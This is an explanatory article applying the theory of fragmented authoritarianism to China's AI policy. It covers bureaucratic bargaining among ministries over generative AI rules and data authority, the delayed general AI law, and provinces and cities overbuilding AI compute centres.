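# Fragmented authoritarianism and the question of whether China acts as one in AI

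## What fragmented authoritarianism means and what it is set against

Fragmented authoritarianism is a theory of how the People's Republic of China makes policy. It holds that, below the top leadership, ministries, provinces and other state bodies with different aims bargain over policy, and that none of them can order the others to comply. Political scientists developed it in the 1980s, largely to explain how China ran its energy industries. It bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the discussion of AI instead describes China as a single competitor in a race, with one goal.

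*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) cites two American policy documents that frame AI as a race. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". The rival is usually pictured as a China in which the Communist Party directs industry, universities and the army together. Specialists in Chinese domestic politics have described a much less cohesive China since the late 1980s. CKGSB's *A political give and take*, an interview with someone who wrote a book on the subject, describes a "massive gap" between their work and that of international relations scholars.

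### The unitary rational actor

The common picture treats a state as a unitary rational actor. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, spelled out what this assumes. The nation has one set of goals, considers one set of alternatives, and makes one estimate of what will follow from each. It then picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest by its goals. Anyone who accepts this can infer from a nation's act that the nation must have had a goal the act served. The assumption also predicts that a nation becomes less likely to choose an option as the option's drawbacks grow.

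Allison gives an example of the trouble this can cause. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was deploying a system to shoot down missiles while it also seemed to be seeking better relations with the United States, and the American president called the combination a paradox. It is a paradox only for someone who expects both policies to serve a single purpose, and they may not if different organisations were behind them.

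Allison therefore set out three ways of explaining what a government does:

- **Rational choice.** The act is the nation's chosen solution to a strategic problem, and the analyst explains it by finding the goal it served.
- **Organisational routine.** The act is the output of large organisations following their standard procedures, which leaders can disturb but cannot closely control.
- **Bureaucratic bargaining.** The act is the outcome of a contest among officials who share power and want different things.

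He illustrated the difference with chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that each side has one player who is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that several people share the black pieces, because black gives up a knight and gains nothing as a side, but the black rook gets the job of guarding the king's palace.

In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book in which Allison developed the three models. He argued that it neither explained the missile crisis nor repaired the conceptual problems of the first edition. The models are probably safer to use as a set of questions to ask about a government than as a tested theory of how one works. Allison himself called the unitary assumption a productive shorthand for many purposes, but complained that people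 forget they are using it.

### The party-state and its ranks

The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party together with the government it directs. The Party's general secretary and the Politburo lead it, and the Politburo's Standing Committee is the small group at the very top. Party commissions, and the "leading groups" from which several of them grew, connect these leaders with the bureaucracy. Each sets direction for several ministries in one policy area and is typically led by a member of the Politburo or its Standing Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government under the premier. It oversees the ministries and a few bodies of similar standing, such as the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the state planning agency and, despite its name, not a Party commission. The army is separate from this structure and answers directly to the Party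 leadership through a body equal in rank to the State Council.

The country is also divided by territory into provinces, then prefectures and cities, then counties, then townships. A Party secretary leads each unit alongside the head of its government. The Party controls appointments to every important post in the ministries and provinces, which is a large part of what makes the system authoritarian.

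Every office has a rank, which determines who can give orders to whom. A minister in Beijing and a provincial governor have the same rank. The ministry can issue national policy in its field, but neither the ministry nor the province can give the other orders. If they disagree, they must reach an agreement or find someone senior to both who is willing to decide.

At lower levels, a local office answers to two lines of authority. Chinese officials use *tiao* for the vertical line, which runs through a ministry and its branches, and *kuai* for the horizontal line, which runs through the local government. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* gives the example of a city's environment bureau, which reports to the provincial bureau and the environment ministry but also works under the city's mayor. If the ministry wants a polluting factory closed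 and the mayor wants it open, the city bureau has conflicting instructions, and the provincial bureau cannot overrule the mayor, who is outside its hierarchy.

### How the theory works

The first evidence for the theory came from the energy sector. Lieberthal and Oksenberg's *Bureaucratic Politics and Chinese Energy Development* (1986) is a study of some 400 pages written for the US Department of Commerce. Their *Policy Making in China* (1988) also takes energy as its main field, and Brødsgaard's *Fragmented authoritarianism integrated fragmentation* traces the term to that book. The fullest short statement of the theory is in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), a volume of conference papers edited by Kenneth Lieberthal and David Lampton. Lieberthal wrote the introduction, and Lampton wrote a long chapter on bargaining.

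Lieberthal begins with divided authority. A large project involves many agencies, and many of them hold the same rank, so none can order the others to cooperate and the project needs their consent. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s widened these divisions. Local governments and agencies gained money from outside the central budget and could spend it on their own priorities. Leaders became less likely to purge or demote people whose proposals had lost, which made officials more willing to argue. The central government also began to demand serious feasibility studies, and agencies used them to gather evidence for projects they already favoured.

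Divided authority leads to bargaining, by which Lieberthal means negotiation over resources among units that can in effect veto one another. Lampton adds that bargaining is most visible where agencies with roughly equal resources need each other's cooperation but can neither compel it nor persuade a senior leader to compel it for them. The leader may not know enough to decide, may not care, may be unable to enforce a ruling, or may belong to a divided leadership.

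Bargaining covered budgets, tax revenue, investment, market shares and jurisdictions. Lampton quotes Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account of fourteen large coal mines in Shanxi province, which had always handed their profits to the provincial government. Under a reform that formally came from the central government, the mines kept their profits and paid a tax to Beijing. This left Shanxi worse off, so Beijing compensated the province by agreeing to collect less revenue from it.

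The Danjiangkou Dam, on the Han River in central China, is a longer example of the process. The State Council approved it in 1958, and the first plan set its height at 175 metres. Hubei province wanted flood control and electricity. Henan province, upstream, wanted irrigation water and stood to receive a large share of the people the reservoir would displace. In 1965 the planners settled on 152 metres to hold down the cost and the number of displaced people, and both provinces objected. The 1966 compromise was a 162-metre dam, with the water held at 145 metres, the level planned for the 152-metre dam, until the resettlement problem was solved. Hubei also agreed to take 80,000 of Henan's displaced people. For much of the construction, which ended in 1974, nobody knew how high the dam would be, and in 1989 officials were still debating whether to raise it.

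Central and local authorities even disagreed about the number of displaced people, which was 356,000 by the central count and 390,000 by the local one. Lampton suspects that the gap had to do with money, since Beijing paid the local authorities for each displaced person. He proposes an "iron law of bargaining", under which an agency or locality will nearly always exaggerate a proposal's costs to itself and understate the benefits. If he is right, this weakens the unitary model, because Allison's rational nation works from a single estimate of consequences, while the leaders here had to choose between estimates prepared by interested parties.

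Because so many bodies can obstruct a decision, officials work hard to build consensus before they act, and they send upwards whatever they cannot settle. A dispute might go from the ministries to the State Planning Commission (the forerunner of the NDRC), then to the State Council, the Politburo and, if the Politburo was deadlocked, the supreme leader. So many disputes could reach the top leaders that they were overwhelmed. In 1982 the government tried to reduce the number by merging the ministries responsible for water and for electric power, so that their quarrels would stay "in the family", as one official told Lampton. Staff kept using the two old ministries' names, and in 1988 the government split the new ministry up again.

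The Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze is the best-known product of this consensus-seeking. Leaders approved it in principle in 1958 and again in 1984, but both times left open questions such as its height, its cost and what would happen to the people in its way. Supporters needed a dam large enough to offer something to every group that could block it, but a larger dam would flood more land and create more opponents. In December 1988 the official magazine *Beijing Review* announced on its cover that the project had the go-ahead. About a month later, Vice-Premier Yao Yilin said that work could not possibly start within five years. The bargaining delayed the dam by decades but did not stop it, and China built it after the national legislature approved it in 1992.

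The bargainers get another chance to shape a policy when it is implemented. Each level of government bends the policy slightly towards its own interests, and after six or seven levels, Lampton argues, the accumulated distortion can be great. Vague orders are distorted most. Some local leaders started projects with their own money without waiting for orders, then presented Beijing with work already under way.

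### Where it applies, by Lieberthal's own account

Lieberthal sorted China's main bureaucracies into six clusters: economic bodies, propaganda and education, personnel, the civilian security organs, the military, and the Party's territorial committees. He acknowledged that the theory rested overwhelmingly on interviews in the economic cluster. No foreign scholar had gained systematic access to anyone with the rank of minister or above, and there was very little evidence about the inner workings of the Party itself.

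The other chapters of the 1992 volume tested the theory in other areas and found much less bargaining. In education, Beijing set vague standards and local offices worked out by trial and error how to meet them. In personnel policy, the main issue was whether officials would comply, which depended on how clear the orders were. In the military, the need for advanced technology seems to have strengthened central coordination. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining is more likely where tangible resources are at stake, where the parties need each other, and where no clear and fixed rules govern the decision. He also found that fragmentation was worst from the ministries down to the provinces, with extraordinary concentrations of power above and below those levels.

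These limits matter for AI because it falls into several of the six clusters. Data centres, chips and subsidies are the kind of tangible resources Chinese agencies have always bargained over. Censorship of what chatbots say about the Party belongs to the propaganda cluster, and military AI belongs to the army's. The theory gives good reason to expect bargaining over those resources, but much weaker reason to expect it over censorship or military AI.

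### Mertha's revision

The bargainers of the 1980s were nearly all officials. In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, Mertha (2009) argued that the rules of policy bargaining had stayed the same but more people had learned to take part. He called the newcomers policy entrepreneurs, a term from the American political scientist John Kingdon for people who invest time, money or reputation in getting a policy adopted. Mertha found them among officials whose agencies' mandates gave them cover to object, journalists and editors, and the staff of non-governmental organisations. Divisions within the state gave them room to act and, often, an ally inside it.

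His main case is a plan for thirteen hydropower stations on and around the Nu River, in the south-western province of Yunnan. In August 2003 the NDRC convened a meeting that approved the plan in two days. The state-owned developer, Huadian, then hurried to get the State Council's approval before a law requiring environmental assessments took effect on 1 December. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the national environment agency, distrusted the haste and asked Wang Yongchen, a Beijing activist, for help. Scholars, journalists and campaigners joined in, and Huadian did not get approval in time. In February 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project by calling for cautious study of it.

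Because dams arouse strong feelings, Mertha chose his second case from foreign trade, a field where outsiders ought to have had no influence. In 2001 Huang Fajing, who made cigarette lighters in Wenzhou, learned that the European Union was planning a child-safety standard that would hurt his exports. Officials told him that lighters were of no strategic importance. He paid for a conference himself, invited the press, and presented the standard as another foreign attempt to hold China back. The commerce ministry had just set up a bureau to deal with trade barriers, and the bureau, which needed a first case, took up his. Delegations went to Europe for years afterwards, with Huang among them. The eventual European rule no longer depended on the price threshold that the Chinese manufacturers had objected to. One manufacturer's problem had become the Chinese government's position, and an observer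 abroad who saw only the delegations could easily have taken it for a national strategy.

Mertha did not claim that China was becoming a democracy. When between 50,000 and 100,000 people occupied the site of another dam, at Pubugou in Sichuan, the authorities responded with a police crackdown and a news blackout, and the protesters gained a year's delay. Outsiders did better when they worked through the state's internal divisions than when they confronted it. His evidence also predates Xi Jinping becoming Party leader in 2012. Bartley argues that rivalry with the United States has since left policy entrepreneurs in the provinces less room to act, and *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) asks whether the model survives under Xi.

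### What the theory does not claim

Fragmented authoritarianism still describes an authoritarian system. Lieberthal wrote that hardly anyone questioned the top leaders' right to make any decision they liked or to redistribute power as they saw fit. No law or institution seriously constrained them. In practice, they were limited by the information that reached them, the need to keep subordinates willing, and their own disagreements. Officials were much more likely to comply when leaders were united and gave clear, detailed orders. China's bureaucracies also lacked the legitimate autonomy that organisations have in a pluralist system, so an agency could stall a policy but could not openly claim a right to refuse it.

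The theory also allows that China has strategies. Susan Shirk argues in her chapter of the 1992 volume that the political line adopted by the top leaders sets the framework for the bargaining. On this view, leaders can be sincere about a national AI plan and still leave open who will pay for it, who will run it and which of its aims will give way when two of them conflict. Bargaining happens outside China too. Lampton tells of Chinese economic officials who visited the United States in 1987 and heard that political connections decide where Washington builds things. One of them replied that this was not very different from the way they did it at home. For Lampton, China is distinctive in how many bodies must agree, or at least acquiesce, before anything happens.

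So the disagreement with the unitary model is narrower than it first appears, and it helps to break that model into its parts. To treat China as one actor in AI, as formal models of an AI race do, is to assume three things:

- **One goal.** The party-state wants one thing from AI, or at least its parts rank growth, political control, military strength and technological leadership in the same order.
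- **One decision-maker.** Some person or small group weighs the alternatives and settles them, and does not merely ratify a deal that others have struck.
- **Faithful execution.** Ministries, provinces and companies carry out the decision as its makers intended.

These assumptions can fail separately. A leader may decide alone, yet the provinces may spend the money on something else. Officials may also faithfully carry out an order that began as a compromise between two ministries with opposite aims.

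## How the central ministries divide and contest AI policy

Four central bodies handle most AI governance in China: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). They sign many of the same documents, but each had a different job before it took on AI. Sheehan mapped them in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* in 2026, after the American and Chinese governments agreed to start official talks on AI. He warns that their turf wars are very hard for outsiders to understand and that parts of his map are informed speculation. It is much easier to establish what each body controls than which bodies competed for it.

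### What each body controls

CAC, the internet regulator, has been the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. According to Sheehan, its main aim was to keep AI from disrupting existing controls on what people see and post online. To that end, it required developers to register their models and to test them before release. CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership.

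The NDRC plans the economy and has great influence over public funding. Before 2023 its main role in AI was building compute, the processing power that AI models need, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. It began with the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme and now has a plan for an integrated national computing network.

MIIT is responsible for industrial uses of AI. It co-signs CAC's AI rules, and its subordinate institutes do much of the technical work behind them, such as writing standards and testing and certifying products. MOST led the implementation of the 2017 national AI plan and was probably its lead author. It still funds major research projects, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has concentrated on advising the leadership and planning how China can master "chokepoint" technologies, which foreign governments could cut off. People in China have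 told Sheehan that the ministry is supposed to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House's science office.

Officials' incentives in these bodies are harder to document, and mostly have to be inferred from their duties. A CAC official presumably has more to fear from a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen massacre than from a start-up that goes bankrupt. An NDRC official, who answers for growth and investment, probably fears the bankruptcy more. MIIT officials have reason to want factories to adopt AI, and MOST officials have reason to want scientific breakthroughs even if nobody makes money from them for years. All of them also care about their agency's standing, which affects budgets and careers. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, an agency's influence depends partly on where it signs in the list of issuing bodies and on whether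 it coordinates the implementation.

*AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says that CAC leads on rules and enforcement, MIIT handles industry and technical standards, and MOST oversees ethical guidelines. In practice, these responsibilities overlap. AI standards come from bodies under MIIT, but also from TC260, a national committee on information security standards that works under CAC. CAC is responsible for protecting data, and the NDRC for putting it to economic use. The ethics of AI research could fall to MOST or, once the research turns into products, to MIIT.

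### One rule from draft to final text

The best-documented conflict came in 2023, over China's first binding regulation on generative AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Chinese leaders saw that their own companies had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, with growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 by Carnegie's figures. CAC nonetheless followed its usual practice and published a strict draft on 11 April, inviting comments until 10 May. It approved a final version internally on 23 May, seven bodies jointly issued the measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

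Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two versions clause by clause. These are the main changes they found:

| Subject | CAC's draft, April 2023 | Joint text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
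| Who must comply | Anyone serving "the public", with no definition of the term | Companies and institutions that develop or use AI without serving the public are exempt; foreign services open to the Chinese public are not |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent the model from generating it again within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it to CAC |
| Profiling of users | Providers may not profile users from their inputs | The ban is gone |
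| Penalties | Suspension or termination of the service in serious cases, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension only |
| Promotion of AI | No equivalent articles | Three articles encourage innovation, shared computing resources and the opening of public data |

The clause on training data mattered most, because developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet and could not have guaranteed that all of it was true. Dropping the fines mattered much less, since 100,000 yuan is trivial for a company the size of Baidu.

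Some parts of the final text were at least as strict as before. Users as well as providers now had to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. CAC also gained the power to have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules. CAC therefore gave ground on data quality, research and penalties but kept control over political content, the subject it cares about most.

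CAC published the draft alone, but the heads of seven agencies signed the final text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The head of CAC signed first and the head of the NDRC second, followed by the ministers of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and then the head of the radio and television regulator. Each of the added departments is to oversee generative AI within its own authority. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers who analysed the measures for clients, point out that the final version also cites the law on scientific and technological progress as one of its legal bases. Sun and Zeng observe that the job of promoting the technology went to bodies such as MOST, MIIT and the NDRC, and not to CAC.

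The development agencies may have softened the regulator's draft. The three promotional articles cover much of those agencies' regular work, and Carnegie describes the NDRC's rise in this period as a challenge to CAC's dominance. MIIT's signature is weak evidence of their influence, because MIIT co-signs CAC's AI rules anyway. The NDRC's is stronger, because the NDRC had played only a limited role in AI policy until then, yet was listed second among the signatories.

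But the evidence that these agencies forced the changes is circumstantial. Sun and Zeng think that several of the main changes came from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from legal experts. The only ministry-linked bodies on their list of likely influences are some research institutes affiliated with MIIT. Carnegie's account is similar. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. These scholars and companies resemble Mertha's policy entrepreneurs more than rival ministries. Chen and Xu argue more broadly, in *State, Society, and Market*, that companies and social groups help to produce China's AI rules and that state-centred accounts overlook them.

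CAC approved its final version only thirteen days after the consultation closed, which left little time for a long dispute. The joint release came almost seven weeks later, and the dates do not show whether the other six bodies rewrote the text in that time or simply signed it.

CAC also had its own reasons to soften its position. According to Sheehan, the top leaders were reassessing the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them, and a regulator with close ties to the leadership would have noticed. Carnegie adds that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user while a post can go viral. CAC would therefore probably have softened the text somewhat even without a dispute between ministries. But if CAC had revised it alone, it would be harder to explain why the NDRC signed second and why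 the text assigned promotional work to other departments.

CAC remained in charge of the rules after they took effect. TC260 turned their general clauses into detailed security requirements, which were still burdensome but made it clearer to developers how to comply. By early September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and been approved to offer services to the public. Carnegie counts 64 generative AI services filed with CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. In March 2025 regulators adopted further rules that have required labels on AI-generated content since that September.

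### Responsibilities that have changed hands

Authority over data was the first to shift. In 2023 the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic value out of data. CAC had led on data until then, but as a regulator, and it lost some of that authority to the new body.

In the same period the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though the government never announced this role. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group for the purpose, but he cannot confirm it and does not know how effective the coordination is. One outward sign of the role is that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023. Carnegie also connects the NDRC's rise with a new kind of review, in which officials assess how a proposed regulation would affect the economy and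 business confidence. Such reviews would give economic planners a chance to object to rules that other bodies write.

The NDRC's most visible gain is AI+, the State Council's plan to spread AI into ordinary use across the economy and government. The name recalls the earlier "Internet+" campaign. In mid-2025 Carnegie compared AI+ to a meme because it had no action plan and assigned no specific duties to individual ministries. The State Council adopted a plan later that year, and the NDRC now leads and coordinates its implementation, a role MOST held under the 2017 plan. The NDRC has since also become publicly involved in international AI policy. In July 2026 it released a programme for cooperation with other countries. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) summarises its eight initiatives, which range from computing power to safety governance.

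MOST also lost its lead on the ethics of AI research. The 2023 *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists MOST first among its issuing bodies. It covers all of science, from genetic engineering of human germ cells to AI models that can manipulate public opinion. A later draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, lists MIIT first, followed by CAC, the NDRC and MOST. The draft covers only AI and requires companies and universities that create AI systems to set up ethics committees or hire outside ones. MIIT announced the final version, which ten departments had issued jointly, in April 2026.

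CAC has moved beyond censorship. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination body that also works under CAC, published the AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0. The framework is a long classification of AI risks and gives considerable space to extreme ones, such as people losing control of AI systems. TC260 is using the framework, which is not a regulation, to guide which technical standards it writes next, and a new working group on AI safety is leading many of them. CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents.

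The ethics reviews under MIIT's rules create a new overlap between agencies. The reviews must examine whether an AI system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). CAC's standards bodies are working on much the same question, and MOST is supposed to advise the leadership on where the science of AI is heading.

### The general AI law

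China still has no general law on AI. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023), and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published a model text. The government then put the project off and, according to Carnegie, made incremental changes to existing rules. One of these changes, in 2025, added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to support AI innovation and strengthen safety supervision, but does not set out detailed duties for companies.

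Officials promised several times in 2026 to move faster on AI legislation. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would accelerate its research on such legislation. In the preface to its legislative plan for the year, published in May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. An NDRC spokesman made a similar promise in July and referred to an AI law by name. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, repeated the commitment on 3 November.

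The legislature's own timetable is much less urgent. The NPC Standing Committee's annual lawmaking plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists fifteen bills already under review and nineteen due for a first reading. AI legislation comes after both, at the end of a third group of preparatory projects, which "relevant parties" are to research and draft and the legislature will review as circumstances allow. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* found that AI legislation was in the legislature's plans for both 2025 and 2026 but that no official draft had appeared. Reporting on Wang's statement, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed that China still had no unified national AI law.

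The result may not be a single statute. Chambers, a legal publisher, interprets the phrase "healthy development" as a shift away from a standalone law towards using existing ones, but the NDRC's statements in July and November suggest that a general law is still the aim.

Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) reports two legal scholars' views on the delay. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended regulating one field at a time and passing a unified law when conditions are ripe, arguing that lawmakers first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work. Dai Xin, of Peking University, wanted the law to focus on a framework that would, among other things, set out who has the authority to decide each kind of question.

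### Bargaining or division of labour

A division of labour among ministries is consistent with the unitary model. A single decision-maker governing a large field would also assign parts of it to specialists and reassign them as the technology changed. Bargaining is the better explanation only for arrangements that such a decision-maker would have had little reason to choose.

Most of the changes since 2023 do not meet that standard, because they can be explained without one ministry defeating another. AI+ reaches into every industry, so the NDRC, the economic planning agency, is an obvious body to run it. By the time the government wrote ethics rules for AI alone, MOST was concentrating on strategy, and MIIT took the lead. CAC already had the register and the tests for AI models, so it could add new risks to them more easily than another ministry could start from nothing. The NDRC's rise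 and the creation of the new data agency are both consistent with a decision by the top leadership, after ChatGPT, to give development more weight.

The data agency's first director had worked at CAC, and Sheehan suggests that the appointment may have been a political compromise. If so, it would resemble how Beijing compensated Shanxi for its lost coal profits. But experience at CAC was also an ordinary qualification for a job in data policy, and a single appointment is weak evidence of a bargain.

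The NDRC's unannounced role as coordinator is harder to explain as a simple division of labour, because leaders who wanted one agency in charge of AI could have said so publicly and let it overrule the others. Instead, they appear to have given the job informally to a body of roughly the same standing as the ones it coordinates, and to have left CAC with its own rules and its own access to the leadership. Lieberthal and Lampton expected agencies to bargain under conditions close to these. Bargaining would also help explain why both CAC and MIIT now have procedures on human control of AI, although governments everywhere duplicate work for more ordinary reasons.

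The delay to the general law fits both explanations. Zhi's reasons for waiting are sensible, and a united government might share them. But the kind of law Dai wants would permanently assign powers that the ministries now share or dispute, so every ministry has a reason to delay it until the terms suit it. A published draft would be better evidence than anything available now. A draft that gives one body authority over the others would mean the leaders had settled who holds these powers, while one that leaves each department to act within its own remit, as the 2023 measures did, would mean the ministries had to keep negotiating.

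## How provinces and cities turn national AI plans into local projects

Ministries write national AI policy, but provinces, cities and counties carry out much of it and spend a great deal of their own money doing so. The process usually starts with a national target, and provincial governments respond with their own plans. Cities and counties then find money for industrial parks, investment funds and subsidies, and companies use it to build projects. Local officials report the results to higher levels of government. At each step, local officials can change the plan to suit their own interests, as Lampton argued of earlier policies.

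### The 2017 plan in the provinces

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It set goals for China to close the gap with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It also set targets for the AI industry's output. The plan called on local governments to "forcefully develop new AI industries" and build AI industrial parks, but, as Bartley points out, it put little emphasis on coordination.

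*Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) compares the provinces' long-term AI plans with the national one. It draws on 580 policy documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title that provincial governments issued between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen provinces had published a long-term plan by the end of 2019, the quickest within three months of the national plan. The city of Beijing did not publish its own until May 2023, when seven provinces still had none.

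The national plan discusses international competition before it turns to economic growth. The provinces had other priorities, as the authors' counts of certain terms and their totals of the output targets suggest:

| | National plan | Provincial documents combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of international competition or competitiveness | 14 | 11 |
| Mentions of national security | 8 | 4 |
| Mentions of defence | 11 | 14 |
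| Output target for the core AI industry, 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 432 billion yuan |
| Output target for the core AI industry, 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 704 billion yuan |

Only about half the provinces published output targets, and Khanal and colleagues had to estimate a few of those from figures for neighbouring years. Even so, the provincial targets add up to far more than the national ones. Security terms almost disappear from the provincial plans, and the documents from Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu contain none. Most references to defence come from provinces such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, which have large military industries to promote. Anhui's plan raises concerns about competition from other Chinese provinces, some of which had already published AI plans. The provinces were also much more interested in applications than in the basic theory that the State Council had made a priority.

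Khanal and colleagues conclude that China's AI effort is not a coherent, well-coordinated national endeavour. The word counts are weak evidence for this. Provinces have no armies or foreign policy, so those that don't mention national security may be leaving it to Beijing, which the unitary model also allows. The output targets are better evidence. Half of the provinces together promised almost three times the national target, which a government dividing that target among them would not have allowed.

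Guangxi, a poor region on the Vietnamese border, adapted the plan most freely. Its companies and universities were weak in AI, yet it issued twenty AI policies in the period, four more than Guangdong, one of the country's technology centres. Its leaders wanted closer economic ties with South-East Asia, so they issued a plan in 2018 to make Guangxi a base for AI aimed at that market, and in 2019 the region held the first of a series of China–ASEAN summits on AI.

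### Money, buildings and tenants

A common source of money for local plans is a guidance fund, a government-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into favoured industries. The local government puts in part of the capital, invites other investors to add the rest, and buys shares in companies it wants to support. It often expects a company to bring some of its business to the area in return. Industrial parks serve the same purpose by offering companies premises, usually on generous terms. Khanal and colleagues report that several provinces committed more than 100 billion yuan each to AI after 2017.

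Compute has become the most visible of these investments. A national compute plan that CSET translated set a 2025 target of more than 300 exaflops (one exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second). About a third was to be "intelligent compute", the kind suited to AI. China had already reached 246 exaflops by June 2024, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). Local governments encouraged construction with two main subsidies: grants to companies that built data centres, and vouchers that paid part of customers' bills for using them. According to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, the central government explicitly endorsed building somewhat ahead of demand, so provinces were not defying it by building capacity before it was needed.

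Beijing also sought to steer where data centres were built. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, launched in early 2022, sends data from the crowded eastern cities to data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. The programme designated eight hub regions, some of them in the east. Ma (2026) explains in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the national energy plan published in June 2026 treats compute as a source of electricity demand, and that the government apparently now also wants western data centres to use up surplus wind and solar power. The largest clusters are now in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Neither had its own AI plan in Khanal and colleagues' data, so cheap power and Beijing's choice of sites probably mattered more than provincial enthusiasm for AI.

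The subsidies attracted state telecommunications companies and large technology firms, but also investors with little knowledge of the business. One project in Guangzhou belonged to Nongshang Huanjing, a company that started in landscaping. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that the project stopped all work in early 2026 after it ran out of cash and its shareholders failed to pay in their capital. Poorer areas took part too. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, at one point planned a 1.5 billion yuan compute centre. Guizhou, a south-western province that has staked much on data centres, keeps building them despite high local debt, although The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) notes that researchers see limited economic benefits for the area.

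### Why officials copy one another

Yicai, a Chinese financial news group, reviewed the five-year plans that cities adopted for 2026 to 2030. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI as an industry to develop, making it the fourteenth most popular choice. The most popular, the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft, appeared in 257 plans.

The best-known explanation is that officials compete for promotion. If the Party promotes the officials whose areas grow fastest, each has reason to chase whatever industry Beijing currently favours. The main evidence is Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou's *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), which followed the careers of provincial Party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

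Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They studied members of the Party's Central Committee from 1982 to 2002 and found no evidence that economic growth improved an official's rank. Connections to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did help. The pattern in the earlier study could therefore have another cause, such as leaders sending people they already favour to provinces that are doing well.

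Both studies end long before the AI boom and concern very senior officials, while mayors and county leaders make many of the decisions about data centres. The promotion hypothesis may hold better at those levels, where fewer officials have a patron in Beijing. It can also hold even if the Party does not reward growth consistently, as long as officials believe that a large new project will help them or that having none will count against them.

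Local governments also have a fiscal motive. They pay for most public services, and a new industry could bring tax revenue and construction work. If revenue also helps officials' careers, as Shih and his co-authors found, the fiscal and career motives are hard to separate. In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026), Guo Jin of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences compares local practice with property development, with governments building the halls and waiting for tenants. But a data centre without customers pays little tax, so the fiscal motive explains the first projects better than new ones in places where existing centres are losing money.

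The way Beijing measures success helps explain why local governments build computing centres that don't meet companies' needs. Huxiu argues that Beijing wanted China to have the ability to supply its own compute, while local officials needed something they could count and report. Their superiors judge them on money invested, racks installed, computing capacity and progress against the plan. A company that rents compute cares about the hourly price of a chip, the reliability of the cluster and the cost of each answer its model gives. An official can therefore be judged a success for building a centre that is too expensive or unreliable for such a company. The losses often fall on a city's investment company, which borrows on the government's behalf, and may appear only after the official has moved on.

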